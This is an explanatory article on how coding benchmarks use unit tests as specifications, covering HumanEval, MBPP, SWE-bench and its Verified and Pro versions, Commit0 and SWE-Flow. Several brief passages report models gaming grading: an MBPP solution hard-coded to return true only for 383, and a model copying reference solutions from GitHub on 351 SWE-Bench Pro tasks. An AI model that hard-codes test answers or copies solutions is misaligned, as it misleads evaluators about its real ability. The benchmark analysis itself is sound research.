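# Unit tests as executable specifications for coding benchmarks, compared with benchmarks built from issues

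## What does it mean to treat a test suite as a specification?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well AI models write software. A model writes code for each task, and a computer runs tests on that code to decide whether the attempt counts. Issue-based benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, take their tasks from problem reports ("issues") in real software projects and use tests only to grade the answer. Other benchmarks build their tasks from the tests. *SWE-Flow* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes working projects, deletes the code that selected tests exercise, and has models write it again. This approach treats the tests as an executable specification, a statement of required behaviour that a computer can check by running it. Software engineers have argued for decades about whether tests can serve as specifications.

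A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code, usually a single function, on chosen inputs and checks the result. Janzen and Saiedian (2005), in *Test-Driven Development*, note that some developers count a whole class as the unit. The check is an assertion, a line stating that something must be true, such as `assert add(2, 3) == 5`. If the assertion is false, the test fails. A test suite is a collection of such tests, and a framework such as JUnit for Java or pytest for Python runs them all with one command. Somebody has to supply the expected answer, here 5. Testers call whatever decides between pass and fail the "oracle", and Meyer (2008), in *Seven Principles of Software Testing*, insists that this decision be automatic because nobody can inspect thousands of results by eye.

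Tests fall between prose and formal contracts as a way of stating requirements. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) contrasts them with prose, which is ambiguous and can't be verified by a computer, and with formal contracts such as theorems in the proof assistant Coq, which are exact but expensive and need specialists. *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* (Fuchs, 1992) had earlier applied the phrase "executable specification" to formal specifications that a computer could run. It defended them against Hayes and Jones's 1989 argument that having to run a specification limits what its language can express.

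The idea that ordinary tests can serve as specifications comes mostly from test-driven development, the practice of writing a test first and then the code that passes it. Kent Beck wrote a testing framework called SUnit in 1994, demonstrated the practice to a colleague in October 1995 and published a book on it in 2002. Beck says he rediscovered the practice, and Janzen and Saiedian mention claims that NASA's Project Mercury worked similarly as early as the 1950s. *Canon TDD* (Beck, 2023) tells programmers to list the scenarios the code should handle, turn exactly one of them into a runnable test, change the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, tidy the design if needed, and repeat until the list is empty. In 8th Light's *Test first* (2013), Robert Martin made the strong claim that tests are specifications, and pointed out that users of the RSpec framework already call them "specs".

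### The parts of a benchmark task

Zhang and colleagues define a task as a tuple of a codebase, a specification, a reference solution and tests. The codebase is software with something missing or broken. The specification is the text that describes what the model must do. The reference solution, also called the gold patch, is the original human-written code, and the tests check that it works. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, use "specification" more broadly, for everything the model receives about the task. The broader sense is more useful because a model can only try to meet requirements it receives, and because it allows tests to be part of the specification.

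The tests in a task fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the incomplete codebase and must pass once the model has finished, so they check the new behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests pass beforehand and must still pass afterwards, so they catch changes that break something else. A solution resolves the task only if it passes every test in both groups. Beck gives programmers almost the same two aims, that what used to work still works and that the new behaviour works as expected.

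A test can play three roles in a benchmark. It can serve only as a grader, run after the model has finished and never shown to it. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, call this evaluation-only testing, and SWE-bench works this way. A test can also be the source of the task. In SWE-Flow, the tests determine which functions to delete, and a language model then writes the task description from the test code. Finally, a test can be part of the prompt, as an example the model reads before writing anything. Liang and colleagues classify studies by experimental set-up rather than title because one paper can contain several of these arrangements and one test can play several roles at once. In R2E-Gym, a training system Jain describes, the same fail-to-pass tests are used to filter candidate tasks, to provide material from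 which a language model writes the problem statement, and to compute the model's reward in training.

### When the request and the tests disagree

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns a person's initials, and the suite's only test is `initials("Ada Lovelace") == "AL"`. A model might submit any of these functions.

| What the function does | Ada Lovelace | Grace Hopper | Meets the request | Passes the test |
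|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the first letters | AL | GH | yes | yes |
| Joins the first letters, with a full stop after each | A.L. | G.H. | yes | no |
| Always returns "AL" | AL | AL | no | yes |

A function that returns "A.L." does what the request asked, since many people write initials with full stops, but it fails the test. A function can pass without even reading its input if it always returns the string the test expects.

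Let S be the set of programs that do what the prompt asks, and T the set of programs that pass the tests. Test-based grading uses membership of T as a stand-in for membership of S. A test that requires a detail the model could not reasonably infer is over-specified, and it rejects correct programs (in S but not in T), such as the function with full stops. A test too weak to detect wrong code is under-specified, and it accepts wrong programs (in T but not in S), such as the constant function. The initials test has both faults, because it is too strict about punctuation and too weak about names. Rejecting correct code lowers a benchmark score and accepting wrong code raises it, so the two errors can partly cancel in an average and leave a plausible score.

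Running the suite settles whether a fix is in T, but deciding whether it is in S takes judgement, because the prompt is prose. Aggarwal and Hu frame that judgement as a thought experiment about competent developers who know the codebase and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. They ask whether every correct fix these developers write would pass. This amounts to asking whether S minus T is empty when S contains only fixes that a competent developer might plausibly write. One of their examples is an issue from Django, a Python web framework, in which a date-selection widget crashes when a request contains an enormous year, month or day. The test accepts only the string "0-0-0". For other kinds of invalid date, the widget already gives back what the user entered, and a programmer who extended this behaviour to enormous numbers would cure the crash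 and still fail.

Sometimes the boundary of S is unclear. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, describes a task about a scrolling log display with a status flag. The prompt can be read to mean that the flag is true whenever the view is at the end of the log, or only when automatic scrolling is also on. The official tests check the starting state only with automatic scrolling on, where the readings agree, so both kinds of program pass. The audit generated an extra test with automatic scrolling off, which the reference solution passed and every model attempt in the audit failed. Adding that test to the benchmark would reject programs that follow one fair reading of the prompt. The audit also counts a prompt as underspecified when it omits a requirement that most otherwise successful models skip. By that rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark have underspecified prompts.

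Over-specification is therefore a relation between a test and a prompt, so it can't be diagnosed from the test alone. If the prompt includes the initials test, the model must satisfy both the request and the example, and the set of acceptable programs shrinks from S to the overlap of S and T. Every program in the overlap passes the test, so the test no longer fails correct code, and a model that still returns "A.L." has ignored a stated requirement. A sentence asking for no full stops would have the same effect without revealing an answer. Neither change stops wrong code from passing, because the programs in T but outside S, such as the constant function, still pass the test. Including a test in the prompt also doesn't fix the tests that the model can't see. A hidden test on "Ludwig van Beethoven" could still require "LVB" from a model that sensibly returned "LB".

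Changing the description can also alter how well the tests match it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) uses 378 short Python problems, each with a description, a reference implementation and an extensive set of tests. One variant omits one or more requirements from each description but keeps the intended behaviour of the original benchmark. A program that violates only the omitted requirements is a valid answer to the shortened description, but the original tests can still reject it.

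### Tests as the whole specification

A benchmark designer could avoid these problems by declaring that the tests are the entire specification. "Correct" then means passing the tests, so S equals T by definition and the tests can't misjudge a program. But this makes the constant function a perfect answer to the initials task, which is plainly not what anyone asking for initials wanted. The question is then whether T matches the set of programs people had in mind.

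In *A Fundamental Duality of Software Engineering*, on Blog@CACM, Meyer says he thinks a test suite generally will not serve as a specification, because even a million tests are only instances and lack a specification's generality. He gives the example of a function that returns 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 for the inputs 0 to 5. Most people expect 36 for 6, but the formula −10 + 5x + |2x − 3| + |2x − 7| fits the same six values and gives 34. For an input of 1,000, squaring gives 1,000,000 and the formula gives 8,980. Meyer also recalls evaluating a system from a contractor whose contract specified 15 test cases. The program handled all 15 perfectly and "did little else", and the client had to pay.

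Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, value tests for their precision, since concrete inputs and expected outputs leave less room for interpretation than natural language does. This precision covers only the inputs in the test. The initials test specifies the exact output for "Ada Lovelace" but not for any other name. A person reading it usually guesses the rule correctly, but a grading program checks only the one name. Tests appeal as specifications largely because of what they convey to a reader, but much of the trouble in benchmarks arises because they constrain a program so little. Meyer adds that people can generate tests from a specification, even automatically, but cannot derive a specification from tests without human intervention. A language model that writes a task description from tests has to attempt this without that intervention, by guessing the general rule from examples.

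Hillel Wayne writes in the newsletter Computer Things that tests can be specifications, but that it is better to treat them as checks on a separate specification. This is useful for benchmarks because a program that passes the tests can be judged wrong only against requirements stated apart from them.

### HumanEval and MBPP

Before tests became the usual way to grade a model's code, researchers often compared its text with a reference solution, using word-overlap measures such as BLEU. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) objected in *SPoC* that such measures capture a program's form and not what it does. Their system translated line-by-line pseudocode into C++. The pseudocode guided the steps of the computation, and the test cases specified what the program should do. The system could run some of the tests while searching for a program, but others stayed hidden until the final check. Its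 score was the share of problems it solved within a limited number of attempts.

Two collections of short Python problems from 2021 extended test-based grading to large language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a docstring, the description that programmers place at the top of a function. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of the code on GitHub, where solutions to many existing exercises were already public. They found that incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

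Chen and colleagues also appealed to test-driven development, which they describe as converting requirements into tests before any implementation begins. Beck, however, calls it a mistake to turn the whole list of scenarios into tests at the outset, because making the first test pass may change the programmer's mind about the others. A benchmark's suite is complete before the model starts, and the model cannot revise it or ask its author what an assertion was for. Programmers who write their own tests rarely face an over-specified one, because they know what they meant.

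HumanEval's metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. Generating exactly k attempts and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n (they used 200), counted the c attempts that passed, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

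The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, out of the n, that contain no success. Each group is a fair sample of k attempts, so one minus this share is correct on average. With n = 5, c = 2 and k = 2, 3 of the 10 possible pairs contain no success, so the estimate is 0.7. The more obvious formula, one minus the k-th power of the failure rate, gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. It is too low on average because it allows the same attempt to be drawn twice. The 2021 Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, and a version further trained on correct standalone functions solved 77.5% with 100 attempts. Reaching the larger figure requires using the tests to pick out the successful attempt, which an ordinary user could not do. Extra attempts also make it more likely that a wrong program will pass a weak test suite.

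*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 problems written by crowdworkers, each with a short description, a solution and three assertions. The prompt normally showed the model all three assertions, and the same three graded the answer. When the specification includes the whole test suite in this way, the remaining problem is that wrong code can still pass. One problem asked for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). The only Woodall number in the assertions was 383, and the model passed with a function that returned true only for 383.

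They considered such hard-coding rare. In a less blatant case, the problem was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. No test string contained the character more than twice, and every sampled solution they examined deleted all occurrences. To measure how common this was, the researchers wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of these under the original tests, and 29 of the 33 under the harder tests too. This suggests that about 12% of apparent solutions were wrong, though the estimate is rough because it rests on only four problems. Mismatches between prompts and tests had a larger effect. The largest model scored 63% on the original versions of 100 problems and 79% on hand-checked versions with clearer descriptions, conventional inputs and corrected tests.

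By 2023, according to Jain, both collections had leaked heavily into training data, and stronger tests lowered models' scores by up to 8%. They also cover only single short functions with no surrounding project. There is no existing behaviour to break, so neither benchmark needs pass-to-pass tests, which became necessary when benchmarks such as SWE-bench began using whole codebases.

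## How does an issue-based benchmark turn a bug report into a graded task?

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, which holds a public record of how programmers fix bugs. A user opens an issue to report a fault or ask for a feature. A contributor answers with a pull request, a proposed set of edits, which the project's maintainers review and merge. A pull request that also adds tests gives a benchmark builder a problem, a solution and a way to check other solutions. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 of these records into tasks, mostly by automatic filtering.

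### From pull request to task

SWE-bench began with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the algebra system SymPy. A pull request was kept if the maintainers had merged it, its text linked it to an issue with a phrase such as "fixes #24", and it edited at least one file with "test" in its path. These conditions left 11,407 candidates.

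A script then split each candidate's edits in two. Edits to test files became the hidden tests, and all other edits became the reference solution. The researchers used the version history to restore the project to the point where the contributor had started the fix. They took the prompt from the text of the linked issue, leaving out anything written after the contributor's first commit because later comments might give the solution away.

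For the last filter, the researchers installed the old version of the code, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the reference solution and ran them again. Comparing the two results gave them the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Tests that failed both times, or that the reference solution broke, don't count toward the grade. The researchers dropped about four in five candidates at this stage, because the code would not install, there was no fail-to-pass test, or the first run produced an error about a missing name. Such an error suggests that the tests call a function the contributor invented for the fix, and nobody could guess its name from the issue.

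The median task has a 140-word problem description and a reference solution that changes about 15 lines in a project of roughly 400,000. It has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so often only one test checks the new behaviour. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the pull request edited, so a model can break a distant part of the project and still resolve the task.

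To grade an attempt, a program takes a fresh copy of the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's edits and runs the tests. If the edits cannot be applied, the program tries to repair their line numbers and context, and scores the attempt as zero if that fails. If the edits are applied, it looks up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in the results. A test that is missing from the results counts as a failure, even if it is missing because of a crash unrelated to the model's edits.

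In 2023, models could not explore a project themselves, so a search program picked the files that went into the prompt. The best model, Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of tasks, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the reference solution edits. Later systems run the model as an agent that opens files, runs commands and tries out changes through a scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools.

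### One task from issue to verdict

Jimenez and colleagues follow one task in detail, from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from code comments. Sphinx's Napoleon extension handles comments that list a function's parameters, some of them under the heading "Other Parameters". The setting `napoleon_use_param` controls how the lists look. A user reported that Napoleon formatted "Other Parameters" wrongly when the setting was on. The issue included examples that reproduced the fault and a snippet of the code the user suspected.

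The researchers gave this task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained on other projects' issues and fixes. The 1,558-line prompt contained the issue, some instructions, the files to edit and an example of the answer format. The model found the right function. The contributor's fix had made this function check the setting first, as the function for ordinary parameters already did. SWE-Llama left out this check, so its code behaved as if the setting were always on.

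One of the hidden tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. SWE-Llama's version produced different text, so the test failed and the task counted as unresolved. This verdict is fair because the user had complained only about the output with the setting on, and a careful programmer would have left the output with it off unchanged. The model's code might have passed a test suite that covered only the reported case.

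### Tests written to confirm one fix

The Sphinx test is fair because it checks something that the issue implies, but nothing in the pipeline guarantees this. The filters establish that the reference solution passes the tests, but not that a different correct solution would.

People write these issues and tests to maintain software, not to set an exam. Users write issues for maintainers who know the project and can ask questions, and contributors write tests for reviewers who can read the fix beside them. Aggarwal and Hu say that most of these tests exist to confirm that one fix works, not to accept every fix that works. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* adds that issues and pull requests often result from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, code and tests don't always match.

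OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one of its text-processing tools ignored an option called `copy`, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" A programmer might reasonably make the option work, or remove it. The contributor and reviewers instead decided to keep the option and warn users that it would be removed later. The hidden test requires this warning, including its exact wording and version numbers.

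The wording came from discussion in the pull request, which the pipeline leaves out of the prompt to avoid leaking the solution. But the pipeline keeps the tests that enforce the outcome of that discussion. Including later discussion in prompts would help with this task but give away the answers to other tasks. This problem is hard to avoid in any benchmark that takes its prompt from the start of a conversation and its tests from the end.

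### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove the unfair tasks by hand. They hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers independently scored each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was, and again on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem.

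The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. From these it selected 500, keeping as many of the longest tasks as possible and choosing the rest at random. One of the 500 is a SymPy task whose issue reports a crash on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The test checks that this input now gives the right expression, so any real fix should pass.

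GPT-4o resolved 16% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024. Some of this gain could have come from removing hard tasks, since reviewers expected 22% of the original tasks to take more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of the tasks in Verified. OpenAI compared tasks with similar time estimates and found that scores rose within these groups too, most clearly for the quicker tasks. This is good evidence that the original benchmark had been rejecting correct code, although the time estimates are rough. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that engineers who timed themselves on four tasks labelled as under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

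The screening also made the benchmark narrower. Reviewers favoured clear requests with obvious solutions. Brand and Denain found that reviewers expected about 90% of the tasks in Verified to take less than an hour, and only three to take more than four hours. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django.

Three reviewers per task did not catch every problem. Aggarwal and Hu cite an automated checker, PAIChecker, which found that the pull request does not match its issue in 13.6% of the tasks in Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that an audit had found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. Scores kept rising, and by June 2026 the highest was 95.5%, from Claude Mythos 5, according to a table in R&D World (2026).

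### SWE-bench Pro

In September 2025, the data company Scale AI released a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Anyone can download 731 of them, which are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Scale AI keeps another 858 private to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The last 276 come from code that it bought from startups.

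Every reference solution in Pro changes at least 10 lines, and the average one changes 107 lines across four files. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two lines changed. To limit contamination, the researchers took the public tasks from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. They expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, but a licence can't guarantee that they won't.

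Each SWE-Bench Pro task starts from two consecutive versions of a project, the second of which adds a fix or a new feature, and doesn't need a usable issue. Human writers gather whatever text exists, such as issues, pull requests and commit messages, and rewrite it as a problem statement in the style of an issue. They then add a list of requirements. If the tests call new functions or classes, the writers also add an interface field that gives the names and inputs the tests expect.

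A task from Open Library, a site that aims to have a web page for every published book, shows what these fields contribute. The problem statement is a request to use Google Books as a backup source of information about books, which a programmer could do in many ways. Under the requirements, a function named `stage_from_google_books` must fetch the data, a particular list must include `"google_books"`, and the program must log a warning and skip the book if a search returns more than one result. A model could not have guessed the function's name. The writers base these requirements on the tests, so the requirements are partly a restatement of the tests in prose.

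Deng and colleagues measured the effect by removing both fields. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions with different names or designs. This probably explains a large part of the drop, but the requirements also specify which files to change and which special cases to handle, which makes the programming itself easier. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

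According to OpenAI, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The table below compares these scores with others on the same benchmark and its revised version.

| Date | Model | Tasks | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 (medium effort), with a $2 limit per task | 731 | 23.3% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, without that limit | 731 | 43.6% |
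| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 731 | 80.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 642 (revised) | 99.4% |

The starting figure of 23.3% makes the rise look steeper than it was. It matches a run in which Deng and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 steps or $2 of spending. GPT-5 at high effort resolved 25.9% under these limits and 41.8% without the spending limit. The rise from 43.6% to 80.3% is still very fast, and it better measures how much the systems improved.

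Scores also depend on the scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested GPT-5.4 with two scaffolds. The model resolved 50.5% of tasks with one that offers only a command line and 54.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. For the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, changing the scaffold raised the score from 37.4% to 52.1%. A gap of a few points between two companies' models may therefore be weak evidence that one model is better.

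The 99.4% comes from a different set of tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks and kept 642, after OpenAI had estimated that about 30% of the originals were broken. They also cut off internet access while models worked. In an earlier run, one model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved only 237 of these once the researchers blocked the site. Repairing unfair tasks tends to raise scores and blocking the internet lowers them, so the rise from 80.3% to 99.4% is not a clean measure of improved ability. But the revised benchmark leaves the best models almost no room to improve. Even on the 51-task "Hard" set, Claude Opus 5 resolved 98.0%, while the weakest model tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, resolved 52.9%.

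### When the reference solution fails

A test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the submitted code. The computer may lack a library, run out of memory or block a network connection. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Benchmark builders can look for both problems by submitting each task's reference solution several times, as if a model had written it, and checking that it resolves the task every time.

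The reference solutions in an issue-based benchmark don't always pass its tests. Engineers at the Centre for Software Excellence ran the reference solutions for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and published the results in *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026). The solutions resolved 454 tasks at first, and 481 after the engineers downloaded the official containers again (packaged copies of the software each task needs). Some of the remaining failures came from their company's network settings, so the engineers ran everything ten times on a clean machine outside the network. There, 491 tasks passed every time, two passed nine times out of ten, and seven never passed.

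Seven tasks out of 500 matter little when a model scores 33%, but much more when it scores 95.5% and leaves only about 22 unsolved. Other organisations might lose different tasks, since the losses depend largely on the machine. Epoch AI, a research group, uses only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Requiring every test to pass makes flaky tests a bigger problem. The median SWE-bench task has 52 tests. If each one independently failed by chance once in 1,000 runs, a correct solution would fail about 5% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵²).

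The same engineers found far more trouble in FeatBench, a set of 156 tasks that ask for new features in Python projects. Its reference solutions resolved only 37.3% of the tasks on average. About a third of the tasks came from a single project, Conan, and these failed every time, apparently because the software was misconfigured. GPT-5's score rose from 21.8% to 41.0% after a first round of repairs to the environment. After further repairs and the removal of one task, the reference solutions resolved 99.8% of the remaining tasks.

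To guard against this in SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues ran the reference solutions several times and dropped any task that did not pass consistently. Even so, faults in the grading programs or the environment were the main reason for 247 of the 480 repairs and removals that Dan and colleagues made. Many of these were small changes to grading files, so the 247 tasks had not necessarily been graded incorrectly. But some faults were serious. One test needed security software that the container lacked, so the test framework skipped the test and the grader counted the skip as a failure. On some Python tasks, the testing tool started up to 128 parallel processes for a small file and crashed without running any tests.

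Checking that the reference solution passes can miss faults that appear only after an agent has worked on the code. Some agents set their edits aside and then restored them, which left outdated compiled files behind. Python loaded these files instead of the agent's new code, so the tests ran against the unfixed program. The reference solution leaves no such files, so it would pass. Dan and colleagues now delete compiled files before grading and apply each model's edits to a clean container. They also check that submitting no edits fails every task, as the engineers at the Centre for Software Excellence recommend. In the revised set, the reference solution passes all 642 tasks and an empty submission fails all of them.

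## How is a benchmark task built from a test suite?

A test-derived task starts from a project whose tests pass, whereas an issue-based benchmark starts from a past change to a project. The builder removes code that some of the tests exercise and asks a model to write it again. The removed code serves as the reference solution, so the builder doesn't need an issue or a pull request. The hard part is deciding how much code to remove. If the builder removes too little, the tests still pass and there is no task, but removing too much breaks unrelated parts of the program.

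### Commit0

Commit0, a benchmark released in 2024, removes almost everything. It uses 54 Python libraries, which are packages of code that other programs can call. Its builders emptied every public function, meaning one intended for the library's users, and deleted the private functions, which only the library's own code calls. An emptied function, or stub, keeps its name and inputs but does nothing:

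```python
def tokenize(text):
    pass
```

An agent receives this skeleton, the library's unit tests, and a document that describes the library's interface. The agent can run the tests while it works, and the same tests grade the finished library.

This works only for libraries with good documentation and thorough tests. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that Commit0 requires well-organised documentation and test coverage above 90%, meaning that the tests run more than 90% of the library's code. The paper criticises this rule for excluding most projects, but high coverage matters because a model can leave a function empty without losing marks if no test runs it.

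In 2024, agents passed some of Commit0's tests, but none rebuilt a complete library. Models have improved greatly since then. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) describes Commit0-Lite, a 16-library subset, as near saturation, "likely because frontier models are trained on its public libraries". If so, part of the improvement comes from models remembering the libraries' code. The OpenHands Index, a leaderboard for coding models hosted by Hugging Face, still included Commit0 in June 2026 as its test of building software from scratch.

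The skeleton already contains much of the library's design, so "from nothing" overstates the task. It shows which files exist, which functions each file contains and what inputs they take. Zhou and colleagues compare the tasks to filling in blanks. This is supported by an experiment in which Samway and colleagues let a lead agent hand part of its work to helper agents, and varied whether the helpers did the planning, the coding or the checking. On ProgramBench, where agents get only a runnable program and its documentation, helpers were most useful for planning. On Commit0-Lite they were most useful for coding, and Samway and colleagues think this is because the skeleton had already settled the plan. Sixteen libraries is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if the stubs supply part of the design.

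A builder can remove most of this help, but not all of it. *The Code of Theseus* (2026) reuses 29 Commit0 libraries and replaces the documentation and stubs with design documents recovered from the software. The agent can run 30% of the tests. It also receives a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests import, because without those names the tests would crash before checking anything. In any task built from existing tests, the model needs some way to learn the names the tests use.

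### SWE-Flow

Zhang and colleagues object that writing a whole library, as Commit0 requires, is such a large task that it's hard to tell from a failure which part was too difficult. They add that programmers don't write a library in a single attempt. The second point is a little unfair, since Commit0 lets agents run tests and revise their code. But smaller tasks would show more precisely what a model can and can't do. SWE-Flow produces them by splitting a project into a sequence of steps, each with its own tests.

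SWE-Flow has to identify the functions each test needs. Reading the source code isn't always enough, because in Python the function a line calls may depend on values that exist only when the program runs. SWE-Flow therefore runs every test and records the calls as they happen. Its tracer keeps a stack, a list of the functions that have started but not yet finished. When a project function starts, the tracer records it with its caller, which is at the top of the stack, and then adds the new function to the stack. When the function returns, it comes off the stack. The tracer ignores calls to outside software.

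The recorded pairs of calling and called functions form a dependency graph for each test, with an arrow from each function to every function it called. Target functions are the ones the test calls directly, and dependent functions are the ones that run because a target function needs them. Helper functions that only prepare the test don't count as either.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the graph produced by tracing can be incomplete for asynchronous programs, which switch between unfinished jobs in an unpredictable order, and for programs that run as several separate processes. Tracing can also miss a function because no test runs the code that calls it.

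#### From graph to schedule

SWE-Flow next turns the graphs into a development schedule, in three stages:

1. It groups together tests that run exactly the same set of project functions.
2. It sorts the groups by the number of functions they run, smallest first.
3. It goes through the groups in order and makes a step from each one that needs a function not yet written. If a group needs nothing new, its tests join the previous step.

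If F(i) is the set of functions that group i runs, the functions to write at that point are

$$N_i = F(i) \setminus \bigcup_{j<i} F(j)$$

or everything that group i runs, minus everything that earlier groups ran.

Suppose a small program converts text into web pages with three functions. `tokenize` splits the text into words and symbols. `parse` calls `tokenize` and arranges the pieces into headings and paragraphs. `render` calls `parse` and produces the page. The project has three tests. Test A calls `tokenize`. Test B calls `parse`, so it also runs `tokenize`. Test C calls `render`, so it runs all three. SWE-Flow produces this schedule:

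| Step | Test | Functions the test runs | Written in earlier steps | To write now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | `tokenize` | none | `tokenize` |
| 2 | B | `parse`, `tokenize` | `tokenize` | `parse` |
| 3 | C | `render`, `parse`, `tokenize` | `tokenize`, `parse` | `render` |

At each step, every function the test runs either already exists or is part of the task, so the model always has what it needs to pass.

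The size of a step depends on which tests the project's programmers wrote. Without test B, the second step would require both `parse` and `render`. With only test C, a single step would require all three functions. A project with many small tests therefore produces many small tasks, and one with tests only for its main features produces a few large ones. Zhang and colleagues note that a builder can also merge consecutive steps to make harder tasks. Merging all of them would mean writing the entire project from scratch.

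#### Removing the code and describing the task

For each step, SWE-Flow removes the code that the model has to write. It empties the target functions but keeps their names, which the tests need. It deletes the dependent functions, so the model can organise the supporting code in its own way. In the version of the example with only test C, the model would see an empty `render` and no `parse` or `tokenize`. The reference solution is the difference between the original code and the stripped code.

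A language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then reads the code of the step's tests, along with two worked examples, and writes a task description explaining what the software should do. Zhang and colleagues chose this model after reading sample descriptions from four models and finding their quality similar. They don't report how often the descriptions were wrong.

The same model also reads each original target function and writes a new docstring for the emptied version, so the specification comes from the original code as well as the tests. The model can therefore describe what the code does, whereas from the tests alone it would have to guess the general rule, as with Meyer's sequence of squares.

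#### The dataset and the results

Zhang and colleagues started with 150 Python projects, each with at least 2,000 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity) and an update in the previous six months. They were able to install 74 of these with every unit test passing. They made 16,061 training tasks from 62 of those projects and 2,020 test tasks from the other 12. The test tasks form SWE-Flow-Bench.

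Most of the tasks are small. The cryptography project has 474 of them, and the average one requires 1.4 functions. In pandas, a large data-analysis library, the average is 5.3. In every project, the average task requires changes to between 1.00 and 1.17 files, so nearly all of them involve a single file.

The researchers tested models on a subset of 589 tasks, made from the first 50 steps of each project (one project had only 39). These tasks are easier than the rest because early steps rely on fewer other functions. In one set-up, the model received the relevant files and answered once, either with a replacement block, which quotes the old code and gives the new code, or with a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. In another, the model worked as an agent in the OpenHands scaffold for up to 30 rounds. The table shows averages over all tasks, calculated from the scores Zhang and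 colleagues list for each project.

| Model | Replacement block | Patch | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 39% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 18% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 6% | not shown |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 33% | 13% | 11% |
| SF-Coder-32B | 44% | 33% | not tested |

SF-Coder is the Qwen model after further training on SWE-Flow's tasks, which took less than two hours on 128 processors. The training clearly helped. Some of the improvement probably came from learning how to format an answer, since the training data used both formats and the patch score rose by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for replacement blocks. DeepSeek-V3's scores show how much the format can matter. It solved 42% of the tasks in one format and 6% in the other, although the programming was the same. Zhang and colleagues also tested SF-Coder only on tasks made by their own method, so the results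 don't establish that this training would help a model fix real issues. (Their text ranks SF-Coder just behind DeepSeek-V3 on replacement blocks, but their project scores put it slightly ahead.)

Tasks with longer chains of calls were much harder. Running as an agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 98% of the tasks from the cryptography project, where the average solution is one function that relies on one level of calls. It solved only 8% of the tasks from the transitions library, where the average solution has five functions and relies on about eight levels of calls. The model is two years old and current ones would surely do better, but the gap between the two projects suggests the dependency graph gives a useful measure of difficulty.

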